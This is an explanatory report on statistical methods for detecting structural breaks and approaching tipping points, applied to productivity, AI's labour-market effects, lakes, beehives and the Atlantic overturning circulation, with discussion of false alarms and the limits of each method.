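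| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Chart that reacts to single values | Cusum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten years with yearly data, or ten months with monthly data.

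The comparison overstates the benefit of monthly data, though, because monthly figures are usually noisier. If each yearly score is the average of 12 independent monthly scores, a drop of one yearly standard deviation equals 0.29 monthly standard deviations. The same chart would then take about 110 months to detect the drop, instead of about 125 with yearly data, so the agency would save little more than a year. More frequent figures help most when they also add information, for example because the agency tests more cases.

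Lowering the limit gives earlier warnings. With a limit of 3 instead of 5, the chart would detect a shift of one standard deviation after about six years, but it would give a false alarm about every 59 years instead of every 465. That is probably a good trade for a single yearly series, because false alarms don't need to be as rare as they are with a limit of 5.

These figures hold only if the agency knows its true average. An average estimated from ten years of scores is typically wrong by about 0.3 standard deviations. An error of that size could cause a false alarm about every 95 years, even with the limit at 5.

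A gradual decline takes longer to detect than a sudden drop. Knoth's software documentation, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, reproduces published delays for a chart that detects changes in one direction only, with the same allowance and a limit of 5.62. This chart would take about 15 years to raise an alarm if the agency's average fell by 0.4 points a year, 22 years at 0.2 points a year, and 62 years at 0.04 points a year. By then the average would have fallen by about 6, 4 and 2.5 points, respectively, so a slower decline is detected later but after a smaller total fall. The delay is most dangerous when the threshold is close or the response is slow.

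### Dating breaks afterwards

In work published from 1998, the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. The analyst tries every allowed way of dividing the series into segments, fits a separate average or trend to each, and keeps the division that leaves the least variation unexplained. The analyst then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would.

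In the drill example, fitting a single average to the whole series leaves squared errors that sum to 103. Splitting the series after year 4 and fitting an average to each part cuts this to 52, the lowest total for any single split. The usual test statistic for this improvement is 9.8. The threshold for significance at the 5% level would be 5.0 if the analyst had chosen the date in advance, but it is about 8.6 because they searched for the best date. The break is still significant, although the higher threshold comes from theory about long series and is only approximate for 12 observations.

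This method searches past data for breaks. Analysts normally require each segment to contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%, because a couple of points aren't enough to estimate a new average. So in 40 years of yearly data, they can't find a break in the last six years. They could rerun the test every year, but each rerun is another chance of finding a false break, so they would need stricter thresholds designed for repeated testing.

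### Updating the odds with each new figure

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, described a method that runs live and produces a probability instead of an alarm. It tracks the *run length*, the time since the last break. Before each new figure arrives, the computer holds a probability for every possible run length r. It then updates them all:

- Run continues: P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) × L(r) × (1 − H)
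- New break: P(0) ∝ the sum over all r of P(r) × L(r) × H

Here L(r) measures how well the data from that run predicted the new figure, and H is the chance of a break in any one period. The computer rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agency's scores have dropped, the short runs soon predict new scores better than the long ones do, so the probability of the short runs grows.

The answer depends on the choice of H, which sets how often breaks are assumed to happen. Suppose breaks happen once in 50 years on average, and the last five scores are 49 times as likely if a break happened five years ago as if none did. A break at that date is then 50% likely. If breaks happen once in ten years, the same scores make it 84% likely. Nobody knows how often human influence over an institution undergoes a lasting drop, so an agency should publish its results for several values of H.

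Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, American share prices from 1972 to 1975, and British coal-mine disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the detected breaks closely matched visible jumps. These demonstrations didn't establish how often the method gives false alarms. The method also assumes sudden jumps between stable periods, so it is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss.

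### How long economists took to notice a productivity shift

American productivity is a good historical test because economists watched it closely and later more or less agreed on what had happened. Output per hour grew close to 3% a year until 1973, about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, and about 3% again until around 2004.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the estimates that economists published at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, lowered its estimate of long-run productivity growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to appreciate the full size of the slowdown.

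The acceleration of the 1990s took about as long to detect. The council's estimate was 1.2% in 1995 and still only 1.3% in early 1999, before it jumped to 2.0% in 2000. Each shift was about as large as the standard deviation of yearly growth. A cusum takes ten years on average to detect a shift of that size, so five years was comparatively fast.

Even a perfect statistical method would have found no acceleration in the productivity data available in 1997. Early that year, official data put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.7%. Two years later, the estimate for 1996 was 2.5%. In late 1999, statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised estimates of past growth further.

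Edge and colleagues showed that a simple rule closely reproduces the published estimates. Each year, the forecaster moves their estimate of long-run growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest figure. After a lasting shift, the estimate moves on average 46% of the way to the new growth rate in five years and 71% in ten. A forecaster who gave new figures more weight would learn faster but would also react more to noise.

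Combining several series can reveal a lasting shift sooner than one series alone. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, by Kahn and Rich, combines productivity with workers' pay and consumer spending, which should follow the same long-run trend. Its model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth or a low-growth period. The model would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years, using only the data available at the time.

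The model's first live test went less well. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich reported that growth remained strong. The model had shown signs of a slowdown from mid-2005, but these disappeared when statisticians revised pay growth upward. In mid-2007, new revisions led the model to date a slowdown to 2004. Its signal wavered after strong growth in 2009, as Kahn and Rich acknowledged in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (2011). In August 2011, another revision raised the model's probability of low growth from about 40% to 90%, seven years after the slowdown began.

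Even with decades of hindsight, studies can disagree about when a trend changed. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, cites studies that place breaks in the late 1960s to mid-1970s, the late 1990s and around 2006. In the paper's own model, the only break is in the early 1970s and the 1990s boom is temporary. The model also implies that households and firms kept behaving for up to three decades as if the slowdown hadn't happened. That lag depends heavily on the model, but it suggests that experts can recognise a change long before most people act on it.

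In the 1990s, anecdotes from companies pointed to an acceleration in productivity before the official statistics did. Anderson and Kliesen, of the St. Louis Fed, found that the central bank's policymakers first suspected the acceleration from this anecdotal evidence, and that Alan Greenspan, their chairman, came to distrust the data. Later revisions proved him right. Anecdotes can be wrong, but this episode is some reason to watch industries that automate early rather than wait for national totals to change.

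### What economy-wide figures show about AI

As of late 2026, AI has not produced a clear break in American productivity. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) used Kahn and Rich's model and put the probability of a high-growth period at 41%, largely because of revised data. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a different model and data to the end of 2025. It estimated 57% from output per hour but only 21% from total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment workers use. With data only up to 1997, the same model gave similarly unclear results, although a boom had already begun.

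A moderate AI effect could go undetected in these figures for decades. If AI raised yearly productivity growth by three quarters of a percentage point, the shift would be about half a standard deviation, and a cusum with a limit of 5 would take 38 years on average to detect it.

Employment figures show a similar pattern. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation, or occupational mix. Its researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch. According to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was widespread. Occupations more exposed to AI showed no related change in employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on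 Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link.

An effect would have to be large to stand out in the occupational mix. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so a change of one percentage point in the mix means 1.6 million people are in different occupations. A change of that size could easily pass for ordinary variation between decades. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 3% of the workforce, the 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among them would equal only about 0.6% of all jobs, so both findings can be true. The mix would also stay the same if every occupation shrank by the same proportion, or if people kept their job titles while AI took over their decisions.

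Survey samples are smaller for narrow groups such as recent college graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

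Such a comparison can miss a real increase, so a finding of "no significant rise" doesn't rule one out. If a survey reaches 2,000 recent graduates each summer and 6% are unemployed, chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points between two summers. Unemployment would have to rise to about 8% for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. This is a rough calculation, and the sample size and unemployment rate are illustrative.

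Separating graduates by field of study gives a different result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the decline came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who takes a worse job doesn't count as unemployed, and an average over all graduates dilutes losses in a few fields. Narrow groups are therefore probably more useful than broad averages for early warning, provided researchers choose the groups before seeing the results.

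### False breaks and wrong explanations

Watching many series brings more false alarms. If an agency runs 100 independent cusums that each give a false alarm every 465 observations, it should expect one every four or five years on yearly data, or every four or five months on monthly data. Someone who tests 100 steady series for past breaks at the 5% level will find about five false ones. An agency can raise its limits or act only when several series move together, but either choice may delay a true warning. Even a real break may not mean trouble, since researchers have found change points in both healthy and dying bee colonies.

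Changing a definition can create a break in the data when nothing in the world has changed. In January 2020, the main US household survey switched to a new list of occupations, so some people's recorded occupations changed even though their jobs hadn't. Statisticians can reduce this problem by classifying the same people under both lists for a while and measuring the difference. An agency that changes what it counts as a human-made decision should do the same with its old and new definitions.

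Standard charts also assume that one year's noise is unrelated to the next. But a weak year often follows another weak year because recessions and staff shortages last. Statisticians measure how strongly each value resembles the one before it with *lag-1 autocorrelation*. If it is 0.5, long-run averages vary about 1.7 times as much as they would with independent noise. Ordinary runs of bad years can then push a cusum over its limit, so false alarms come far more often than the textbook figures imply. Analysts can model the persistence and chart only what the model doesn't explain. But if they fit the model to a period when the decline had already started, they may mistake part of the decline for normal persistence.

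Finally, people may date a break correctly but blame the wrong cause. The 1970s slowdown began around the time of the 1973 oil shock, and economists at first blamed oil prices and inflation. Some later suspected environmental regulation, and economists still have no settled answer, according to The National Interest's *What We Can Learn From America's 1970s and 2000s Economic Slowdowns*. Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?* describes the economist John Fernald's finding that the slowdown of the 2000s started around 2004 and was concentrated in industries that produce or heavily use information technology. The financial crisis of 2007–2009, which was easy to blame, came after the slowdown had begun.

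Fernald could rule out the recession because a cause can't come after its effect. Timing is much weaker evidence for a cause, because many things happen in the same year. A break in white-collar employment in late 2022, for example, could be due to AI, interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. An agency whose drill scores fell in the year it adopted AI could look for stronger evidence by checking whether scores fell most on the tasks its staff had handed over to AI.

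## Measuring whether a system is losing its ability to recover

The methods described so far detect a change once it shows up in the level or trend of a statistic. That may be too late near a *tipping point*, a threshold at which a small push moves a system into a different lasting state. But as a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called *critical slowing down*, and researchers have spent about 20 years trying to use it as an early warning.

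A system that is losing its ability to recover behaves much like a marble in a bowl that is getting shallower. After a nudge, the marble rolls back more slowly and strays further from the middle, even though its resting place hasn't moved.

### Why recovery slows

The equation used earlier for the tax office, dx/dt = r + x − x³, can also describe a lake. Let x be near 1 when the water is clear and near −1 when algae have taken over, and let r fall as fertiliser washes in. The clear state disappears at r = −0.385. (The equation is symmetrical, so the figures below also apply to the staff-run office as r rises towards 0.385.)

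Suppose the lake is resting at a stable value x\* when a storm pushes it a small distance y away. Replacing x with x\* + y gives:

dy/dt = (r + x\* − x\*³) + (1 − 3x\*²)y − 3x\*y² − y³

The first bracket is zero because the lake was at rest. If y is small, y² and y³ are tiny and make almost no difference. That leaves:

dy/dt = −ky, where k = 3x\*² − 1

The disturbance therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, and after time t a fraction e^(−kt) of it remains. The recovery rate k reaches zero exactly where the clear state disappears.

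In most systems nobody can watch a single disturbance fade, because new ones keep arriving. But k also affects two statistics that anyone can calculate from a series of measurements. One time step after a measurement, a fraction e^(−k) of the deviation is left, plus whatever new disturbances have added. If the new disturbances are unrelated to the old ones, this fraction is the lag-1 autocorrelation:

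autocorrelation = e^(−k)

The other statistic is the variance V, the average squared deviation. Over a short time dt, deviations shrink by a factor of 1 − k·dt, so their squares shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2k·dt. The variance therefore loses 2kV per unit of time, while new disturbances add a steady amount, N. The two balance when 2kV = N, which gives:

variance = N/(2k)

As k approaches zero, autocorrelation approaches 1 and variance grows without limit. The last column of the table gives the smallest sudden push that would tip the lake.

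| r | Resting state | Recovery rate k | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance, compared with r = 0 | Push that tips the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 10.5 | 0.11 |

Much of the rise in autocorrelation comes late. At r = −0.30, the lake has gone 78% of the way to the tipping point, but autocorrelation is only 0.43. When autocorrelation reaches 0.83, about 1% of the distance is left, and an ordinary storm may tip the lake before autocorrelation gets that high.

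A manager could try to get more notice by extrapolating k², which falls in roughly a straight line near this kind of tipping point if r falls steadily. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to forecast tipping within a chosen period. In the lake, k² is 4.0 at r = 0 and 0.73 at r = −0.30, and a line through these two points reaches zero at r = −0.37, close to the true tipping point. Real forecasts are much less certain, because k must be estimated from noisy data and pollution may speed up, slow down or stop.

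### From a series of measurements to a warning

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the usual procedure and applied it to a simulated resource that collapsed after about 970 time steps:

1. Take equally spaced measurements from before any collapse.
2. Subtract a smoothed curve to remove the slow trend. A steady decline makes neighbouring values look alike, which would raise autocorrelation even if recovery were as fast as ever.
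3. Choose a window, often half the length of the record. Calculate autocorrelation and variance inside it, then slide it along and repeat.
4. Measure how consistently each indicator rises, using Kendall's tau.
5. Repeat these steps on many simulated series that resemble the data but have no change in recovery, and check how often they produce an equally strong rise.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of values in a series. It is the number of pairs that rise minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. The values 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.4 contain six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises scores 1. In the simulated collapse, autocorrelation had a tau of 0.94.

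High values of tau can also occur by chance, especially with a long window. Neighbouring windows then share nearly all their data, so a random swing persists from one to the next and looks like a trend. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2022) simulated 400 series in which conditions never changed. A tau that 10% of the series reached with a window of 5% of the record was reached by 40% of them with a window of 50%. Some studies still use 50% windows, including *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (2026).

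Short records can miss an approaching tipping point. Chen and colleagues also simulated a resource that was nearing one. With 2,000 or more observations, tau was mostly positive, but with 200 or fewer it was negative about as often as positive. Even 200 monthly figures take almost 17 years to collect.

How analysts prepare the data also affects the indicators. To remove the trend, they subtract a fitted curve. A curve that is too smooth leaves some of the trend in the data, while one that follows the data too closely removes the slow swings that the indicators are meant to detect. Filling gaps with interpolated values can create autocorrelation. Better instruments can also raise it, according to *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024). A newer satellite sensor adds less measurement noise, which raises autocorrelation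 but lowers variance. Real slowing should raise both, so a disagreement between them is a clue that the change may have another cause.

An analyst who tries enough windows and smoothing curves will probably find a combination that gives a strong signal. Anyone publishing a warning should therefore report how the result changes across all reasonable choices, preferably ones they listed before seeing the data.

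### Collapse without warning, and warning without collapse

Slower recovery is a sign of one route to collapse, called *bifurcation tipping*, in which conditions gradually worsen until the stable state disappears. Other routes may give no sign.

A sudden shock can tip even a system that recovers quickly. The lake in the example is most resilient at r = 0, but a chemical spill that moved x by more than 1 would still tip it. In *noise-induced tipping*, an unlucky run of ordinary disturbances tips the system. In *rate-induced tipping*, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, just as a runner who can manage every speed on a treadmill may still fall if the belt accelerates too quickly. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, point out that such a system may remain stable at every moment, so the usual indicators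 can fail. Dakos and colleagues note in their 2024 review that some rate-induced tipping might still produce a signal.

Even bifurcation tipping can occur without a visible warning in the data. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed this in fairly simple ecological models. Slowing may affect one combination of quantities but barely appear in the quantity being measured. Researchers need a detailed understanding of the approaching collapse to know what to measure, and they often gain it only afterwards.

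False warnings can occur because recovery can slow before smooth, reversible changes as well as abrupt ones. Changes in the disturbances can also cause them. If storms get stronger, variance rises, and if bad weather comes in longer spells, autocorrelation rises, even though the lake recovers as fast as before. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals without an abrupt change ahead.

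### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that had relied on a mathematics instructor's testimony. The instructor had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The mistake was to treat this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

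Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that tests of critical slowing down invite the same mistake. Researchers often pick a system that collapsed and look for a signal beforehand. This can show what share of collapses had a signal first, but a lake manager needs to know what share of signals are followed by a collapse. If collapses are rare, most signals can be false alarms, as in the earlier flood example.

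Choosing only collapsed systems can also make the signal look stronger. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. They then calculated variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window over 500 measurements from before each collapse. Both indicators were more likely to rise in the populations that died out than in the simulations as a whole.

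A population has to fall quickly to die out by chance, since it tends to recover if it lingers above the threshold. Several drops in a row look like larger swings and stronger autocorrelation. These cases don't count as successful warnings, even though the populations did die out, because they were still likely to recover at the time of the warning.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the same 266 populations, and it gave no false signals. They warn that this doesn't make such models immune to the fallacy.

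Their criticism applies to much of the published record. In the 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had tried early-warning indicators on real data. The indicators performed well in 67.8% of them and badly in only 3.4%, with mixed or inconclusive results in the rest. The reviewers treat the high success rate with caution because most of the studies looked back at known tipping points and journals prefer positive results. Of 65 indicators, 44 were tested in only one paper.

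### Experiments that worked

Researchers can avoid the fallacy by running experiments and following every population or lake, including those that don't collapse. Several such experiments support the theory.

John Drake and Blaine Griffen (2010) gradually cut the food supply of some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept conditions constant for others. Signs of slowing recovery appeared in the underfed populations about eight generations before the tipping point. Lei Dai and colleagues (2012) grew yeast that depends on its neighbours to help digest sugar, so a population that gets too small dies out. With heavier daily dilution, fluctuations in the yeast population became larger and lasted longer. Annelies Veraart and colleagues (2012) obtained a similar result by disturbing cyanobacteria and timing their recovery.

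Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea outdoors by slowly adding largemouth bass to a small American lake until its food web changed. They left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, members of the same group fertilised two lakes and stopped fertilising one when the indicators signalled an approaching algal bloom, and the algae there subsided. This is probably the most encouraging result, because someone acted on the warning in time, but it comes from a single lake.

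These researchers knew which change they were causing and took frequent measurements of something closely connected to it. People monitoring wild populations rarely have those advantages. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* (2017) reports no sign of the signal in two threatened bird species. In 2026 Pejman Rohani and Drake, who had found the signal in water fleas, reported no evidence of it before American measles outbreaks between 2006 and 2025.

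### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed test of an earlier study's proposal to use hive temperature to predict which honeybee colonies would collapse. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, and a cheap sensor can record the temperature without disturbing them. The paper separates three questions that other studies often treat as one.

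In three mathematical models of a bee colony, the healthy colony shrinks as more foraging bees die, until its stable size reaches zero at a critical death rate. The decline has no sudden jump like the one in the lake example, but the colony still recovers more slowly as the death rate nears the critical value, which could in theory provide a warning.

The researchers simulated a bee colony at ten different death rates and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant signal, however often they sampled. Significant signals appeared only with about 1,600 days of data at each rate. That is more than four years, and a beekeeper would have lost the colony long before then.

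To test whether the indicators predict collapse, the researchers used records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five colonies had been left infested with *Varroa* mites and five had been treated. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. The researchers calculated each indicator using only the data available up to that point, as a beekeeper would have to, and used AUC to measure how well its trend separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

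| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but they rose in healthy hives too. Someone who looked only at the infested hives might have concluded that these indicators worked. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better indicator than either.

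Falling temperature was still a poor warning sign of collapse. With the trigger level that worked best for daily averages, it produced a warning in all six surviving colonies but in only two of the four that collapsed. With the 20-minute readings, it produced a warning in all ten colonies.

Proverbio and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. Temperature often stayed steady while the number of bees fell, so it was a poor substitute for counting them. Every hive also cools towards winter. The death rate may have changed too quickly for the theory to apply. The disturbances were strongly correlated between readings, whereas the formula for autocorrelation assumes they are independent.

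Ten hives are too few to support a firm conclusion. With four colonies collapsing and six surviving, chance alone would typically shift an AUC by about 0.2 if each colony counts once. None of the scores in the table is clearly different from 0.5, and the apparent advantage of average temperature could be luck. The simulations are stronger evidence against the method, because they show that even an ideal sensor would need far more data than a beekeeper can collect. The researchers add that an imperfect warning a month ahead could still be useful if it lets beekeepers take preventive action.

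### Newer methods

Nathaniel and colleagues' recent method tries to fix a specific weakness of earlier indicators, their handling of rate-induced tipping. It learns a simplified description of how a system normally moves and responds to outside pressure, then measures how badly that description fits over time. A growing error suggests that the system can no longer keep up. In simulations of rate-induced tipping, autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not the system tipped, while the new measure rose much more in the runs that tipped. The team also tested the method on real records, including a power blackout and an ancient change in climate. These records came from systems already known to have changed, so the tests are exposed to the prosecutor's fallacy and can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

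Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, try to tell whether an approaching change will be gradual or abrupt. They fit an equation to small deviations u from the resting state:

du/dt = μu + su³

The value of μ is negative while the system is stable and reaches zero at the threshold, so it carries the same information as the recovery rate. The new information is in s. If s is negative, larger deviations meet stronger resistance and a new state emerges gradually. If s is positive, resistance weakens as deviations grow, and the system can jump. In simulations, the estimate of s improved when records were longer, noise was stronger and the system was closer to the threshold. These conditions also make a random jump more likely to come first, so the method may be both accurate and useful for only a short period.

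Another approach uses a single snapshot of many connected parts, such as every patch of a forest, instead of a long record. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, explains why this has given inconsistent results. The variance across patches combines lasting differences between them with the fluctuations that grow near a tipping point. If some patches have always had more trees than others, that difference can hide the growing fluctuations. Subtracting each patch's earlier baseline helps, if there is a record of it. Other popular snapshot measures don't always change in the same direction before a tipping point. In one set of simulations, the same measure on the same network sometimes rose and sometimes fell before tipping, depending on which pressure was building up.

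Ashwin and colleagues focus on when to trust a forecast. They require that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, and that disturbances be small. The analyst also needs a reliable estimate of the recovery rate, with its margin of error, and a good reason, beyond a close fit to past data, to think the trend will continue for the whole forecast period.

Early warning can fail when one system drives another. Suppose a slow system tips and, in doing so, puts pressure on a faster one. The faster system may have looked stable throughout the slow build-up because the pressure on it had hardly changed. Any warning about it may then come only while the slow one is already tipping, which leaves far less time than the original build-up would suggest.

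## What monitoring of climate tipping points has shown

Climate scientists have tried these methods on systems much larger than a lake. Their most disputed case is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. It moves about 1.2 petawatts of heat across the subtropics (Lohmann 2025, *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*), roughly 60 times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

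The AMOC could tip because it depends on salt that it carries north itself. Salty water is denser than fresh water, so it sinks more easily once it has cooled in the north, and this sinking keeps the circulation going. If rain and meltwater dilute the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the flow slows. The slower flow carries less salt north, so the water there becomes even fresher. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in a simple model that this feedback can produce two stable states, and evidence from ice cores and the seabed suggests that the AMOC has switched abruptly before.

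### Twenty years of direct measurement

Since 2004, a line of moored instruments called RAPID has measured the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) at 26.5°N, between Florida and the African coast. *Shifting currents* (Voosen, 2026) describes a ship's crew waiting for a mooring to surface with two years of data. The flow averages about 17 million cubic metres of water a second (17 sverdrups). Five ship crossings between 1957 and 2004 had suggested a decline, but Lohmann notes that much of the apparent decline may reflect the seasons in which the ships sailed.

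Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, calculate that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) weakened by 0.95 Sv per decade between April 2004 and March 2024. If there were no underlying trend, a trend this large would appear by chance about 17% of the time. In October 2026, the National Oceanography Centre reported in *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* that the weakening had continued.

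Other researchers get almost the same trend from RAPID but are more confident in it. *Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N* (McCarthy, Hug and colleagues, 2025) puts the weakening at 1.0 Sv per decade, with a range of 0.4 to 1.6 that excludes zero. The difference in confidence probably comes from how analysts account for weak years tending to follow weak years. A scientist quoted by the Plymouth Marine Laboratory (2026) said that there was no direct evidence of weakening yet, and that detecting it confidently would take about 60 years of data.

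Rahmstorf and Caesar reply that a trend short of statistical significance isn't evidence against a slowdown, and that many indirect records also point downward. A referee of their draft objected that they seemed to count any downward trend as support. More years of data should settle part of this dispute. A rough calculation suggests that if the trend and the noise stay as they are, about 31 years of data would give an 80% chance of a significant result. That fits the RAPID team's view, reported by the National Oceanography Centre (2025), that measurements must continue until at least 2034.

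Measuring only part of the Atlantic overturning circulation can exaggerate how much the whole has changed. Xing, Elipot and colleagues (2026), in *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution*, found that the contribution from the Atlantic's western edge at 26.5°N fell by 2.6 Sv per decade, almost three times as fast as the total. Changes at the eastern edge offset most of this fall.

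McCarthy and colleagues consider the measured weakening of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) inconsistent with a collapse in the middle of this century. This is only mildly reassuring, because a steady trend is weak evidence of how close a threshold is. Lohmann points out that the AMOC's strength could change abruptly, or even rise, before a collapse.

### Why longer records rely on the sea surface

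Twenty years of measurements are too few to detect slowing recovery in a system whose natural swings last decades. Researchers therefore use *fingerprints*, quantities with longer records that should vary with the AMOC. The most common is the surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic, south of Greenland, minus the global average. Ships between Europe and North America have recorded temperatures there since the 19th century. This patch of ocean has cooled while the world as a whole has warmed, as expected if the AMOC is bringing less heat. Smolders (2024) cites reconstructions of this kind that show a weakening of about 3 Sv since 1950.

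Some researchers attribute the cold patch to winds and clouds, which also affect sea surface temperature. Rahmstorf and Caesar respond with a comparison of ten climate models, in which the patch disappears when the simulated ocean can't circulate.

A fingerprint that tracks the AMOC's average strength well may not track its fluctuations, which researchers need to measure recovery. The early records also have large gaps. One widely used data set fills them in a way that moves uncertain values towards the average, which understates variance in years when few ships took measurements. Variance therefore appears to rise as coverage improves, even if the ocean hasn't changed.

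### A warning, a date and a rebuttal

Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, found signs in eight temperature and salinity fingerprints that the circulation (AMOC) was recovering more slowly from disturbances. Boers estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for disturbances becoming more persistent, a known cause of false warnings. Boers concluded that the AMOC had probably become less stable but did not forecast when it might tip.

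Two years later Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the AMOC would reach the threshold. They fitted an equation much like the one for the lake to a sea-surface fingerprint and assumed that the pressure on the AMOC had been growing at a constant rate. Their central estimate was 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. News organisations around the world reported the estimate.

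Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested a method for predicting when a system will collapse. They applied it to a simulated system that had no tipping point, but whose average drifted downward and whose disturbances became more persistent. The method gave a collapse date every time because it assumes a collapse is coming.

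They then applied it to other records of the real ocean. The estimated collapse date fell in this century with the temperature data the Ditlevsens had used, but after the year 3000 with another respected data set. Including other fingerprints extended the range of estimates beyond the year 4700. When they repeated the calculation on 200 equally plausible versions of a third data set, in some cases almost a quarter of the runs gave no collapse.

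The assumption of steadily growing pressure is also doubtful. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that the warming effect of carbon dioxide has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850 but would continue to do so only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use. The Ditlevsens' fitted equation implies that disturbances fade within months, whereas climate models show the AMOC's strongest swings lasting 5 to 100 years. The method can mistake such a swing for an approach to the threshold.

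Boers co-wrote this critique, and the team still stands by the earlier finding. The slowing of recovery remained statistically significant after they allowed for errors in the temperature data. With the same errors included, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to never. Detecting a loss of stability requires far fewer assumptions than dating a collapse, so the warning can still be valid even if the date is rejected.

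### Models that may be too stable

If the AMOC is losing stability, realistic climate models might be expected to show it too. In *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, Ben Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing recovery from disturbances in simulations of 1850–2014 by 27 models from CMIP6, an international comparison project. None of the models showed it in the sea-surface fingerprint, although the real ocean does.

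The researchers infer that nothing else in the simulated climate produces a false signal in this fingerprint, so the real signal probably comes from the AMOC. This is reasonable, but it depends on the models simulating the rest of the North Atlantic well. The simulations also lack the real record's gaps and changing instruments, which might produce a false signal.

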